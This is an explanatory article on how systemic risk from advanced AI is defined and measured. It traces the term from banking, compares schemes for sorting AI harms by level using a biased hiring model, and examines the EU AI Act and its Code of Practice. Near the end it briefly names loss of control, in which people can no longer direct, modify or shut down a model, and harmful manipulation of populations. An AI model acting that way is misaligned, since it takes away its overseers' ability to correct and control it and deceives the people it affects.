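# Systemic risk from advanced AI: how risks to individuals, organisations and societies are defined and measured

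## What risk, harm and systemic risk mean

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can do damage on very different scales. A chatbot may give one person dangerous medical advice. A faulty model may halt the work of one company, or disrupt a whole economy if thousands of organisations rely on it. Researchers and lawmakers use the term "systemic risk", taken from banking, for dangers at the largest scales, but they define it in different ways. Some use it to mean the breakdown of a system through the links between its parts, while others include any danger big enough to harm society as a whole.

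### Basic terms

Harm is damage that has already occurred to a person, an organisation, an institution or the environment. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, lists what counts as harm involving AI in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024). The list covers injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and of legal protections such as labour law, and damage to property, communities or the environment. It includes harms at different levels, from an injury to one patient to a power cut that affects everyone on the grid.

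Risk concerns harm that may happen in the future, and combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. A one-in-ten yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people gives an expected toll of one death a year (0.1 × 10), and so does a one-in-ten-thousand yearly chance of a disaster that kills ten thousand (0.0001 × 10,000). Few people would treat these as the same problem. In *Systemic Risk*, a survey of the economic literature, De Bandt and Hartmann (2000) keep likelihood and severity separate for this reason. They note that full-blown financial crises are rare, which may lead some people to worry less about them, but that the consequences can be very severe.

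The OECD defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of the listed harms. Suppose an AI tool recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug and a nurse notices in time. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The OECD would class it as a "hazard", a broader term that, according to its explanatory post *Name it to tame it*, also covers circumstances that could plausibly lead to harm, such as a known fault that has not yet done any damage. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), however, counts near misses as incidents, and adds that no consensus definition had emerged as of July 2025. Two databases can therefore report quite different numbers of "AI incidents" for the same year even if both are accurate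 by their own definitions.

Much of the debate concerns general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms can build into many products. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, recounts how European lawmakers chose this term as a catch-all after the release of ChatGPT had nearly derailed their draft AI law. A provider develops a model or system and supplies it to others, while a deployer uses it in its own work. If a hospital uses a note-taking product that a software firm has built on another company's model, the hospital is the deployer, the software firm is the provider of the system, and the other company is the provider of the model.

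### From bank runs to the crisis of 2008

The standard example of systemic risk is a bank run that spreads to other banks. A bank lends out most of its deposits and often keeps less than five per cent of them in cash. If frightened depositors all try to withdraw their money at once, even a bank with sound loans can run out of cash and default. Other banks have lent to it or hold deposits with it, so its default leaves them short of cash too. Schwarcz (2008), in *Systemic Risk*, describes this happening in the Great Depression, when about 2,000 American banks failed each year from 1930 to 1933 and many companies went bankrupt because they could not get credit.

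Researchers disagree about how many of those banks failed because of their links to other banks. Schwarcz cites Gary Richardson's estimate that contagion (the passing of failure from one bank to the next) and chains of illiquidity account for between a third and a half of the failures. He contrasts this with the view of Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason that most banks failed through weaknesses of their own.

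The term itself came later. *Things are different today* (Renn, Lucas and colleagues, 2017) traces it to discussions about global finance after the postwar system of fixed exchange rates collapsed in the 1970s. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) dates its entry into policy to a 1990 report by a committee of central bankers. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, published the report as the *Report of the Committee on Interbank Netting Schemes*, but it is usually called the Lamfalussy report, after the committee's chairman, Alexandre Lamfalussy.

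Netting means cancelling out what banks owe one another so that they pay only the differences. Say bank A owes B 100, B owes C 100, and C owes A 90. Without netting, the banks pay 290 in total. With it, A pays 10, C receives 10, and B neither pays nor receives anything. The Lamfalussy committee found that netting could cut the value of payments by 80 per cent or more in certain cases. Smaller debts often mean less danger, but some schemes share a defaulter's losses among all members, so a bank can lose money when another bank fails, even if the two never traded. The committee warned that netting could shift and concentrate risk in ways that made one institution's failure more likely to undermine the rest. It called this systemic risk, which it defined as the risk that one institution's failure, or its inability to pay on time, will lead others to fail or run out of cash.

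The 2008 financial crisis made the idea of systemic risk much more widely known. Traditional bank regulation, as Renn and colleagues describe it, dealt with banks one at a time, for instance by making each hold a minimum of capital. Rules against systemic risk are designed for the financial system as a whole, for example by adjusting banks' capital requirements when credit in the economy departs from its usual trend. Christian Noyer, then governor of the French central bank, called systemic risk "THE risk that financial regulation has failed to capture". In 2010 the European Union created the European Systemic Risk Board to monitor it.

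### The classic definitions compared

Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk*, gave one of the most quoted definitions of systemic risk, "the risk or probability of breakdowns in an entire system", as opposed to breakdowns of single parts. The evidence for it is co-movement, meaning that most or all of the parts fail or fall together. They found three different ideas of systemic risk in the literature. A *big shock* hits most of the economy at nearly the same time. In a *chain reaction*, bank A defaults on a debt to bank B, and if the loss is larger than B's capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses), B also fails and defaults on its debt to C. The chain stops at the first bank with enough capital to bear the loss. In a *common shock*, one bank fails, and depositors and lenders pull their money out of similar-looking banks before they know which are really in trouble. This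 can happen even if the banks owe each other nothing.

All of these involve co-movement, so the definition covers them without distinguishing between them. Kaufman and Scott knew that the difference matters. They note that systemic risk appears most often in the historical record when it is defined as a big shock, which is true almost by definition, and they doubt that contagion has caused solvent American banks to fail.

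Schwarcz, a law professor, wanted a definition that could guide regulation, and his has two stages. An economic shock, such as the failure of a market or an institution, must set off a chain of failures or a chain of significant losses to financial institutions. As a result, capital must become more expensive or harder to get. He included markets because of cases like Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that came close to default in 1998 after Russia defaulted on its bonds. The US Federal Reserve feared that the fund's trading partners would all rush to close their positions at once, drive prices down and freeze some credit markets, so it brokered a settlement of the fund's debts. Schwarcz also sets limits. Normal market downturns do not qualify, and he warns against using the term afterwards as a political label for any large financial failure. (Hacker and colleagues credit him with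 a different definition, about cumulative losses along a chain of institutions. That wording goes back to Kaufman (1996), in *Bank Failures, Systemic Risk, and Bank Regulation*, and Schwarcz quotes it as one of several that contradict each other.)

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which set up the European Systemic Risk Board, defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could have serious negative consequences for the EU's internal market and for the real economy, meaning production and trade outside finance. A 2019 amendment added the real economy "of one or more of its Member States".

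| Definition | What sets it off | What happens inside the system | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, 1990 | One institution fails or cannot pay on time | Others fail or run out of cash as a result | Not specified |
| Kaufman and Scott, 2003 | Not specified | Most or all parts break down together | Not specified |
| Schwarcz, 2008 | An economic shock | A chain of failures or of significant losses | Capital becomes dearer or scarcer |
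| European Union, 2010 | Not specified | Disruption | Possible serious damage to the internal market and the real economy |

The first and last rows differ most. The 1990 definition consists only of a mechanism, a chain in which one failure causes another, which the 2010 regulation does not require. A cyberattack that shut every bank in Europe at the same moment would meet the regulation's definition but not the 1990 one, because no bank's failure would have caused another's. The regulation's preamble does list interconnectedness among the criteria for judging which institutions matter to the system, along with size and substitutability (whether others could take over the services of one that failed).

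Critics have found gaps in these definitions. *Notes from the Vault*, a commentary series from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, rates Kaufman and Scott's definition as probably the best to date but finds "breakdown" vague. For example, it is unclear whether the 2007 run on a single British bank, Northern Rock, amounted to a risk of breakdown in the financial system. Renn and colleagues object that the definition also covers the bankruptcy of one firm, or even the lighting of a match, since an entire system breaks down together with most of its parts. This objection is much weaker once the system is named, as it is when Kaufman and Scott write about banking. Renn and colleagues make a stronger case against definitions based on consequences. They criticise a 2009 definition by three international financial bodies, asking what counts as "serious" damage to the real economy and how anyone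 can know beforehand that an event has the "potential" to cause it. The EU's wording is similar enough to raise the same questions.

### Beyond finance

The term was already used outside finance before the crisis. The OECD's *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century* (2003) applies it to risks to "the systems on which society depends", such as health, transport, the environment and telecommunications. The report examines natural disasters, industrial accidents, infectious diseases, terrorism and food safety, but not financial markets. It does not count car accidents as systemic because they affect individuals but have only an isolated impact on society. Road deaths add up to a very large number, so the size of the harm was not the OECD's only criterion. Either a chain of events or a single catastrophic event could severely damage a vital system, and a risk could count as systemic if it affected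 such a system without bringing all of it down.

Renn and colleagues regard this as a preliminary hint at best. They see no plausible way to decide how large the impact must be, how many people make up a "society", or how heavily those people must depend on the system. They start instead from agreed examples, such as the financial crisis, climate change and international tensions that could end in a world war, and identify what these have in common. In their account, systemic risks are global, densely interconnected and non-linear, so that a small push past a tipping point can have a huge effect, and more than one future is possible. Read strictly, "global" excludes a banking collapse within one country, which Kaufman and Scott expressly include.

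### Two meanings

De Bandt and Hartmann (2000) distinguished a narrow and a broad sense of systemic risk. The narrow sense covers domino effects, in which trouble at one institution or market spreads to others in sequence. The broad sense also includes wide shocks, such as severe recessions, that damage many institutions at the same time. They consider spread between institutions or markets the core of the concept, because wide shocks hit other industries just as hard.

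Outside finance, the broad sense has widened further, and authors now also call a risk systemic because the harm to society would be very large, whether or not any institution fails. The EU's AI Act leans towards this use. Carey notes that the Act is concerned with wide effects on society, whereas in finance the term describes cascading internal failures. Systemic risk can therefore mean the risk of a breakdown or the risk of very large harm, and either event can happen without the other.

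Suppose a heatwave kills five thousand people in a fortnight, most of them old and alone at home. No death causes another, and the hospitals, power grid and water supply keep working, so the harm is enormous but no system has broken down. Now suppose a large bank cannot settle what it owes on a payment network one Friday afternoon. Its creditors needed that money to settle their own debts, so they cannot pay either, and by evening transfers between banks have stopped. (Kaufman and Scott quote a Federal Reserve policy statement that describes this sequence.) The central bank lends the missing money, the banks settle on Monday, and nobody is hurt. The failure spread through the links between banks and stopped the payment system, but it did little lasting harm.

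The two senses can also coincide, as they did in 2008. If the heatwave pushed up demand for electricity until the grid failed and hospitals lost power, it would be systemic in both senses. Researchers who study worst cases use a separate term, "global catastrophic risk", for the scale of harm. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, define it by loss of life and well-being on a global scale, with the death of a tenth of humanity as a rough marker. They associate "systemic" with the way a whole system can fail or amplify a small disruption. They argue that global catastrophic risk and systemic risk belong together in practice, because the damage from almost any global hazard depends on how the world's connected economies and institutions respond to it.

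How people can respond to a systemic risk depends on which sense of the term applies. De Bandt and Hartmann note that an early emergency loan to a troubled bank can stop its problems from spreading. A shock that weakens all banks normally calls for general measures, such as open market operations by the central bank. In the heatwave, cooled rooms and visits to people living alone might have saved lives, but stronger safeguards between institutions would not have.

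## How writers divide AI risks into levels

Writers on AI risk agree that harm to one person differs from harm to a whole society, but they draw the line between the two in different places. This is mostly because some sort risks by who suffers the harm, others by how severe and widespread it is, and others by what caused it. Applying all the main schemes to one example shows how much a risk's classification depends on that choice.

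Suppose an AI model screens job applications and marks down anyone with a gap of more than a year in their work history. Most of these people took time off to raise children, look after a relative or recover from an illness, and could do the job well. The model wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in ten. At first only one firm uses it. The firm receives 500 applications a year from qualified people, so it wrongly turns away 50. A thousand firms of the same size then adopt the model, and eventually so does nearly every employer in the country, which has ten million qualified job-seekers.

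The middle stage needs some arithmetic. The thousand firms receive 500,000 applications from qualified people. Say each person applies to ten firms, which makes 50,000 people. If every firm had its own screening method, with the same error rate but unrelated mistakes, a typical applicant would get about one wrong rejection in ten applications. The chance of ten wrong rejections would be one in ten billion (0.1¹⁰). With a shared model, all ten firms reject the same 5,000 people, and none wrongly rejects the other 45,000. The total is 50,000 wrong rejections either way. (Real firms would set up the model differently, so this is an extreme case.)

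### Who suffers the harm

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes harm to people, to organisations and to ecosystems in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Harm to people ranges from a violation of one person's rights, through discrimination against a group, to harm to society. Organisations can lose money, business or reputation. Ecosystems include both nature and interrelated systems such as global finance and supply chains.

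When one firm uses the hiring model, it harms people, because 50 applicants lose a fair chance, and it harms an organisation, because the firm loses good staff and may face lawsuits. When a thousand firms use it, both harms grow but stay in the same categories. Even a million rejections across the labour market count as harm to people, because NIST includes society in that category. They would count as harm to an ecosystem only if the labour market counts as an interrelated system, as global finance does. The scheme therefore separates very large harm from damage to a connected system, much as the two meanings of "systemic risk" do.

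These categories may change. A notice on the online edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) announces a revision of the framework and says that the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Smuha (2021) defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and distinguishes three levels of harm by whose interest is set back. Individual harm sets back the interests of one person. Collective harm is the sum of such harms to the members of a group, who may be strangers to one another. Societal harm sets back an interest that everyone shares and that goes beyond the sum of individual interests. Her example is a biased facial recognition system, which harms each person it discriminates against and people of colour as a group. It also harms society, because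 everyone, including people the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats people equally.

The hiring model causes individual and collective harm from the start, but it is less clear when societal harm begins. Smuha finds all three types of harm in the use of a single facial recognition system, but also writes that societal harm typically comes from widespread or repeated use and often becomes apparent only later. On that reading, a mistake clearly affects society's interest in equal treatment if every employer makes it, but hardly does if only one firm makes it.

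In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) use only two scales, the individual and the societal. They count harms to individuals and groups as societal once these are "sufficiently widespread", without giving a number. Both they and Smuha would count a million wrongful rejections as societal harm, but Critch and Russell can do so by adding up individual losses, whereas Smuha requires harm to a separate interest that the whole society holds. The difference matters when few people are directly harmed. A few court rulings that rest on a faulty AI tool would hardly be widespread, but in Smuha's account they may already harm society by damaging trust in the justice system, which matters even to people who never go to court.

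Neither scheme has a level for organisations, and neither does the one in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024). ("Foundation model" is largely another name for a general-purpose model.) Its social level covers effects on particular groups as well as on society, so the hiring model belongs on both the individual and the social level even when only one firm uses it. The biospheric level covers damage to ecosystems and the planet. It would include the electricity and water that the hiring model's data centres use, but not the model's rejections.

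### How severe the harm is and how far it reaches

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) arranges risks from individual and local harms, through catastrophic ones, to existential ones. A catastrophe affects about a tenth of the world's population over a wide area, but humanity can eventually recover. Humanity can never recover from an existential disaster, because everyone dies or civilisation permanently loses its potential.

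Grey and Segerie list biased hiring among individual and local risks, alongside car crashes and leaks of personal data. That category fits biased hiring at one firm and probably at a thousand firms, but bias across a national labour market is harder to place. They write that today's local risks harm thousands to hundreds of thousands of people, while their threshold for catastrophic risk, a tenth of humanity, is roughly 800 million people. A million people shut out of work in one country would fall between the two. However, they also describe catastrophic risks as affecting "millions to billions of people", which would include this case, so its level depends on which description one uses.

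A single line also combines how many people are harmed with how badly each is harmed. Grey and Segerie reproduce a grid by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that separates the two. Its axes are scope, which runs from personal and local to global and then to future generations, and severity, which can be imperceptible, endurable or crushing. Crushing means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. One rejection by one firm is personal and endurable. For someone whom every employer rejects for twenty years, the harm may be crushing, yet its scope is only "local", Bostrom's term for harm to one region or one distinct group. The spread of the model has increased the severity of the harm more than its scope, which is easy to miss if one only counts victims.

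### What causes the harm and who answers for it

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), sorts risks mainly by cause. Its three categories are malicious use, such as fraud and cyberattacks; malfunctions, such as false information and misleading advice; and systemic risks, which it defines as those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy.

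By this logic, the hiring model malfunctions when it wrongly rejects an applicant. If an employer had chosen the model to keep mothers out, the case would look more like malicious use, even though the same people would lose the same jobs. When the whole labour market relies on the model, the harm results from widespread deployment and so becomes systemic, at least if the model is general-purpose. Each wrongful rejection is still a malfunction, though. A case can be systemic and also belong to one of the first two categories, because those describe what went wrong, while "systemic" describes how widely people use the technology.

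In practice the report would not cover the example. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, all of which the 2025 edition included. Its chapter on systemic risks covers jobs and human autonomy, but the section on jobs is about AI replacing workers rather than workers being selected unfairly.

Grey and Segerie also sort risks by cause, into misuse, misalignment (a system pursuing goals that its makers did not intend) and systemic risks. They warn that these categories overlap, and cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which did not fit neatly into one category.

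Critch and Russell further divide societal-scale harms by accountability, using a sequence of yes-or-no questions. They first ask whether one identifiable group is mainly accountable for the technology. If not, they call the type diffusion of responsibility. If so, they ask whether the creators expected a major impact on society, whether they expected a serious risk, whether they intended harm, and whether they acted for a state. The answers give five more types, from technology with a "bigger than expected" impact to weaponisation by states.

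The hiring model could fall under any of several of these types, even if it rejected the same million people in each case. If its maker built it for one client and other firms copied it, its impact was bigger than expected. If the maker aimed at the whole market and believed the model was fair, the result was worse than expected. If the maker knew about the flaw and kept selling the model, it showed what Critch and Russell call wilful indifference. If many suppliers and employers each contributed a little to the flaw, responsibility was diffuse. These distinctions do not measure the size of the harm, but they matter a great deal for deciding how to respond. For example, a warning may be enough if the maker did not know about the flaw, but would be useless if it did.

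### When a local failure becomes systemic

Hacker and colleagues ask when a local failure becomes a systemic risk. They collected seven definitions of systemic risk from finance, complexity science, climate research and nuclear safety, and drew four criteria from them.

The first is the scale and scope of the damage, which must reach a large part of a system. For discrimination, they look for effects on substantial portions of protected groups across the EU. Fifty rejections at one firm fall far short of this, while a million in one country come much closer.

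They also look for collective harm, meaning damage that exceeds the sum of individual losses. If nobody with a career break can find work, carers may disappear from whole professions, and younger people may put off having children or looking after their parents. Biased hiring also harms the economy because, as Hacker and colleagues point out, it stops employers from matching people with the jobs that suit them best.

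Another criterion is that the harm may be irreversible. One firm can correct its model and invite the 50 applicants to try again. But after ten years of rejections from every employer, many people will have lost skills, savings and pension rights. Hacker and colleagues argue that apologies and model updates cannot undo the effects of systematic exclusion.

The last criterion, complexity, covers the links and feedback that make harm spread in ways that are hard to predict. In the example, each rejection lengthens the gap in an applicant's work history. Someone who has been out of work for ten months may still be looking for a job at one year, after which the model will mark down every application. Critch and Russell tell a harsher story. Employers use an algorithm to predict whether an applicant will be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders cannot find jobs, and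 some of them steal to get by. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, and the resulting arrests make its predictions seem accurate.

Of the four criteria, irreversibility has the weakest basis in the seven definitions that Hacker and colleagues collected. None of them mentions it, though a climate definition refers to how long a risk lasts. It also fits banking crises poorly, since most of them end. Hacker and colleagues do not explain how many criteria a risk must meet or how to weigh one against another. They find all four in each of their three cases (discrimination, false statements by chatbots, and environmental damage), which gives little guidance on a risk that meets only two. They do say that false statements by chatbots are not systemic as long as they remain exceptional. This applies even when the harm to one person is serious, as when ChatGPT falsely linked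 a Norwegian man to child murder.

The framework also has four "levels", but these describe how AI connects to the rest of society, and all of them could harm the same people. The hiring example can take a different form at each:

- At the single-model level, many organisations depend on one model, so one flaw affects them all. Hacker and colleagues themselves give the example of a biased language model whose errors spread into hiring, lending and content moderation. The thousand firms with one screening model belong here.
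- At the multi-model level, different models fail together because they have similar training data or designs. The firms might buy from twenty suppliers, all of which trained their models on old hiring records that penalised career breaks.
- Model-platform integration means that AI is part of a large online platform, which can amplify its errors. A job site might use the model's scores to rank candidates, observe that employers rarely contact people near the bottom, and push those people lower still.
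- Model-institution integration means that AI is part of high-stakes work in government, finance or law enforcement. A public employment office might use the same scores to decide who gets retraining, so that the people whom employers turn away also lose the help they need.

The levels are useful because each calls for a different remedy. Firms that share one flawed model can switch to another supplier. Switching doesn't help if every supplier's model has the same flaw, and correcting a model doesn't remove the years of bad scores already in an employment office's files. Hacker and colleagues also use the levels to argue that the EU's AI Act defines systemic risk too narrowly.

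### The same case in different places

| Scheme | One firm | A thousand firms | The whole labour market |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | People and organisations | People and organisations | People and organisations; ecosystem if the market counts as an interrelated system |
| Smuha | Individual and collective | Individual and collective, increasingly societal | Individual, collective and societal |
| Critch and Russell | Individual | Unclear, as they set no threshold | Societal |
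| Domínguez Hernández and colleagues | Individual and social | Individual and social | Individual and social |
| Grey and Segerie | Individual and local | Individual and local | Between local and catastrophic |
| Bengio and colleagues (if bias were in scope) | Malfunction | Malfunction, perhaps systemic | Malfunction and systemic |
| Hacker and colleagues | Not systemic | Possibly systemic, at the single-model level | Systemic, at one or more levels |

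The schemes differ least on the first and last stages. All of those that sort by victim class the 50 applicants as harmed individuals, and all can class the final stage as a harm to society. The schemes differ most on the stage with a thousand firms, where the harm extends beyond any one organisation but has not yet spread across the whole market. The shared model has already caused 5,000 people to be rejected from every job they applied for, which a scheme that counts only wrong rejections would not capture.

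### Do the levels overlap too much to be useful?

One objection to all such schemes is that their levels overlap. If a single rejection harms a person, a firm and a society, filing it under only one level seems arbitrary, but filing it under all three means counting it three times in any total.

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed 167 papers on the harms of foundation models and recorded which levels each paper touched on. Their results suggest that the individual and social levels overlap heavily for bias, but not for every kind of risk. Bias was the most common topic, with 71 papers linked to the individual level and 71 to the social level. Misinformation had 45 at each. Cybersecurity appeared in 37 papers at the individual level and 27 at the social level, and environmental damage in 8 at each of these levels but 19 at the biospheric level. A paper counted towards a level if even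 one of the harms it listed referred to that level or implied it, so the counts reflect how researchers write about harm more than where harm falls.

Defenders of the levels can accept that they overlap. Smuha writes that the three types of harm are connected but that one can assess each separately. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) list the consequences of each kind of AI failure separately for individuals, organisations and whole systems, because people experience harm, assign blame for it and deal with it differently at each scale. On this view, each level is a way to examine an event's effects, and one event can have effects at several levels.

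In the hiring example, each level needs a different measurement. Finding out whether one applicant was harmed means reviewing that application. A firm needs its error rate, which it can estimate by interviewing a random sample of the people its model rejected. It will probably also measure different things from everyone else. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues describe a company that discovers racial bias in its screening software and worries mainly about its reputation, while policymakers worry about rights and equality. For society, the important number is how many qualified people no employer will take. No firm can work this out from its own records, because each of the thousand firms would see a ten per cent error rate whether the model had shut out 5,000 people completely or almost nobody. Adding up the firms' reports would not help, because the total is 50,000 errors in both cases.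 Somebody would have to follow the same applicants from firm to firm.

It is harder to show that each level has its own responsible party. A rejected job applicant would complain to the employer, which made the decision. But Hopkins and colleagues note that a hiring tool may reject people without a useful explanation, which leaves them little to challenge. The employer may blame the software supplier, the supplier may blame the company behind the underlying model, and that company may reply that the others misused it. NIST holds that everyone involved shares responsibility, and warns that developers and deployers may measure risk differently. Smuha describes this as a problem of "many hands" that arises among the parts of an AI system, among the people in an organisation that uses it, and among the organisations in a network.

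At the level of society, there may be nobody to hold responsible, since every employer in the example could be using a legal product legally. Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, argues in *Collective Societal Risks* (2026) that harms which build up through repetition and scale largely fall between existing legal categories, because EU rules concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and identifiable harm to individuals. Individual lawsuits are unlikely to fill the gap. Smuha points out that victims often do not know that an AI system has harmed them, and those who do may find the loss too small to be worth a court case. Each applicant with an unexplained rejection is in this position. Smuha proposes borrowing from environmental law, which lets members of the public challenge certain decisions without proving that they have suffered harm themselves.

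## Systemic risk as a legal category

The EU's AI Act gives the main duty to deal with systemic risk to the model company, rather than to the software supplier or the employer. The duty applies only to models in the legal category "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Providers of other general-purpose models mostly have to provide documentation and have a copyright policy. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that on 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained powers to enforce the rules.

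### The definition clause by clause

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk in one sentence with four parts. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, a page of an annotated online edition of the Act, quotes the definition in full.

The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. Hacker and colleagues find three ways to read "specific". Under the first, a risk counts only if older models do not pose it at all. That would exclude nearly everything, since older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation. Under the second, a risk counts if the most advanced models make it significantly more likely or more severe. Under the third, a risk counts if it comes from any ability that the most advanced models have, even one that simpler models share, such as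 writing text. Hacker and colleagues would prefer the third reading but conclude that the law supports the second, partly because guidelines from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, treat high-impact capabilities as particular to the most advanced models.

Comparing risk levels gives odd results for the hiring model. Suppose an old model and the newest one both wrongly reject one in ten qualified applicants with career breaks. The newest model adds no risk, so its bias is not systemic in the Act's sense, even if every employer in Europe uses it and a million people cannot find work. But if the old model gives a would-be poisoner almost no help and the newest gives a great deal, that risk can qualify as systemic even if nobody has been hurt.

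The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". On a narrow reading, this means an economic effect, which fits with EU lawmakers basing the Act on their treaty power to harmonise the internal market. Hacker and colleagues argue for a wider reading in which fundamental rights are part of the market, because EU law shapes the market around them. They admit the wording does not settle which reading is correct. Biased hiring would probably pass even the narrow test, since it affects who gets work, but a flood of false statements about private individuals might not.

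This impact must come from how widely the models are used, or from actual or "reasonably foreseeable" damage to people's health, their safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. Regulators therefore need not wait for damage to occur. The definition sets no minimum number of victims or financial loss.

Finally, the risk must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning the firms that build products on a model and put them to use. Products built on one flawed model usually fail together because they share it, rather than one bringing down another, as happens when bank failures spread. The definition does not require a system to break down. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes at length from Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. The recital's examples include major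 accidents, harm to democratic processes and help with building weapons, and the last is a chain reaction.

### How a model enters the category

A model enters the category if it has high-impact capabilities. Regulators can establish this with benchmarks (standard tests) and other technical tools, but the Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). For language models, a common estimate of this number is six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data would need 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. According to Carey, the count also includes later fine-tuning and the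 computation used to generate artificial training data.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. A company planning a very large training run may therefore have to give notice before the run ends. With the notification, it can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof. If it does not support its arguments well enough, the Commission rejects them and the model stays in the category.

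Article 51 reads as if high-impact capabilities were enough to classify a model as one with systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues argue that the model must also pose systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it, since otherwise the label would apply even to a very capable model with near-perfect safeguards. The provider's right to object supports their reading, because letting a provider disprove systemic risk would make little sense if capabilities alone determined the classification.

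The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider criteria in an annex to the Act, which include the model's size, training data, autonomy and number of users. The annex presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Carey objects that the Act does not explain how to weigh the criteria against each other. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the category and keep it current.

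Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that their developers never release to the public. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, but a company might use an unreleased model for many other purposes.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance harder than expected. The amendments did not change the training threshold, which is still 10²⁵ operations in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act as of 30 July 2026. The Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and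 must do so when necessary to keep up with the technology.

The number of models above the threshold keeps growing. Carey puts it at about 25 in 2025, and reports that 63 models had reached a tenth of the threshold by the end of 2024. The definition of high-impact capabilities can instead remove models from the category, because it compares each model with the best at the time. A model that qualifies now may fall behind within a year or two. Hacker and colleagues call this a moving target, since an older model could drop out even though its risks and uses had not changed.

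### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice tells companies which dangers to look for, which Article 3(65) does not. Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission, and it appeared in July 2025. The part on systemic risk is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Signing is voluntary, but providers who do not sign must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, only official European standards can confer a presumption of conformity with the Act, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. Hacker and colleagues therefore seem to be mistaken when they write that signatories benefit from this presumption.

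Appendix 1 of the Code sets out how a company applies the Act's definition of systemic risk. The company starts from five types of risk, one for each of the five things the definition protects, and uses them to list the dangers its model might pose. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to infrastructure, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental harm and the concentration of power.

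The company then examines the nature of each risk. Three characteristics are essential, and they repeat the Act's own conditions: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread through the value chain. Six others merely contribute. A risk is more likely to be systemic if it

- grows with the model's capabilities;
- grows with the model's reach;
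- can materialise faster than people can respond;
- can set off chain reactions or other systemic risks;
- is hard or impossible to reverse;
- allows a few people or events to cause disproportionate damage.

The legal category therefore does not require chain reactions, which De Bandt and Hartmann placed at the core of systemic risk in banking. It also does not require irreversibility, one of the four criteria that Hacker and colleagues propose.

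Under the Code, a company must always assess four risks, whatever others it finds. The first is that a model helps people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or contributes to accidents with such materials. The second is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The third is cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated attacks on computer systems. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

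Biased hiring is not among the four listed risks. A signatory would have to consider it under fundamental rights, but could then set it aside as not specific to advanced capabilities. Hacker and colleagues see this as a serious gap, since large-scale discrimination could threaten society as much as some of the listed risks. They attribute the gap to a compromise between negotiators who wanted to focus on extreme risks and others who gave equal weight to existing harms.

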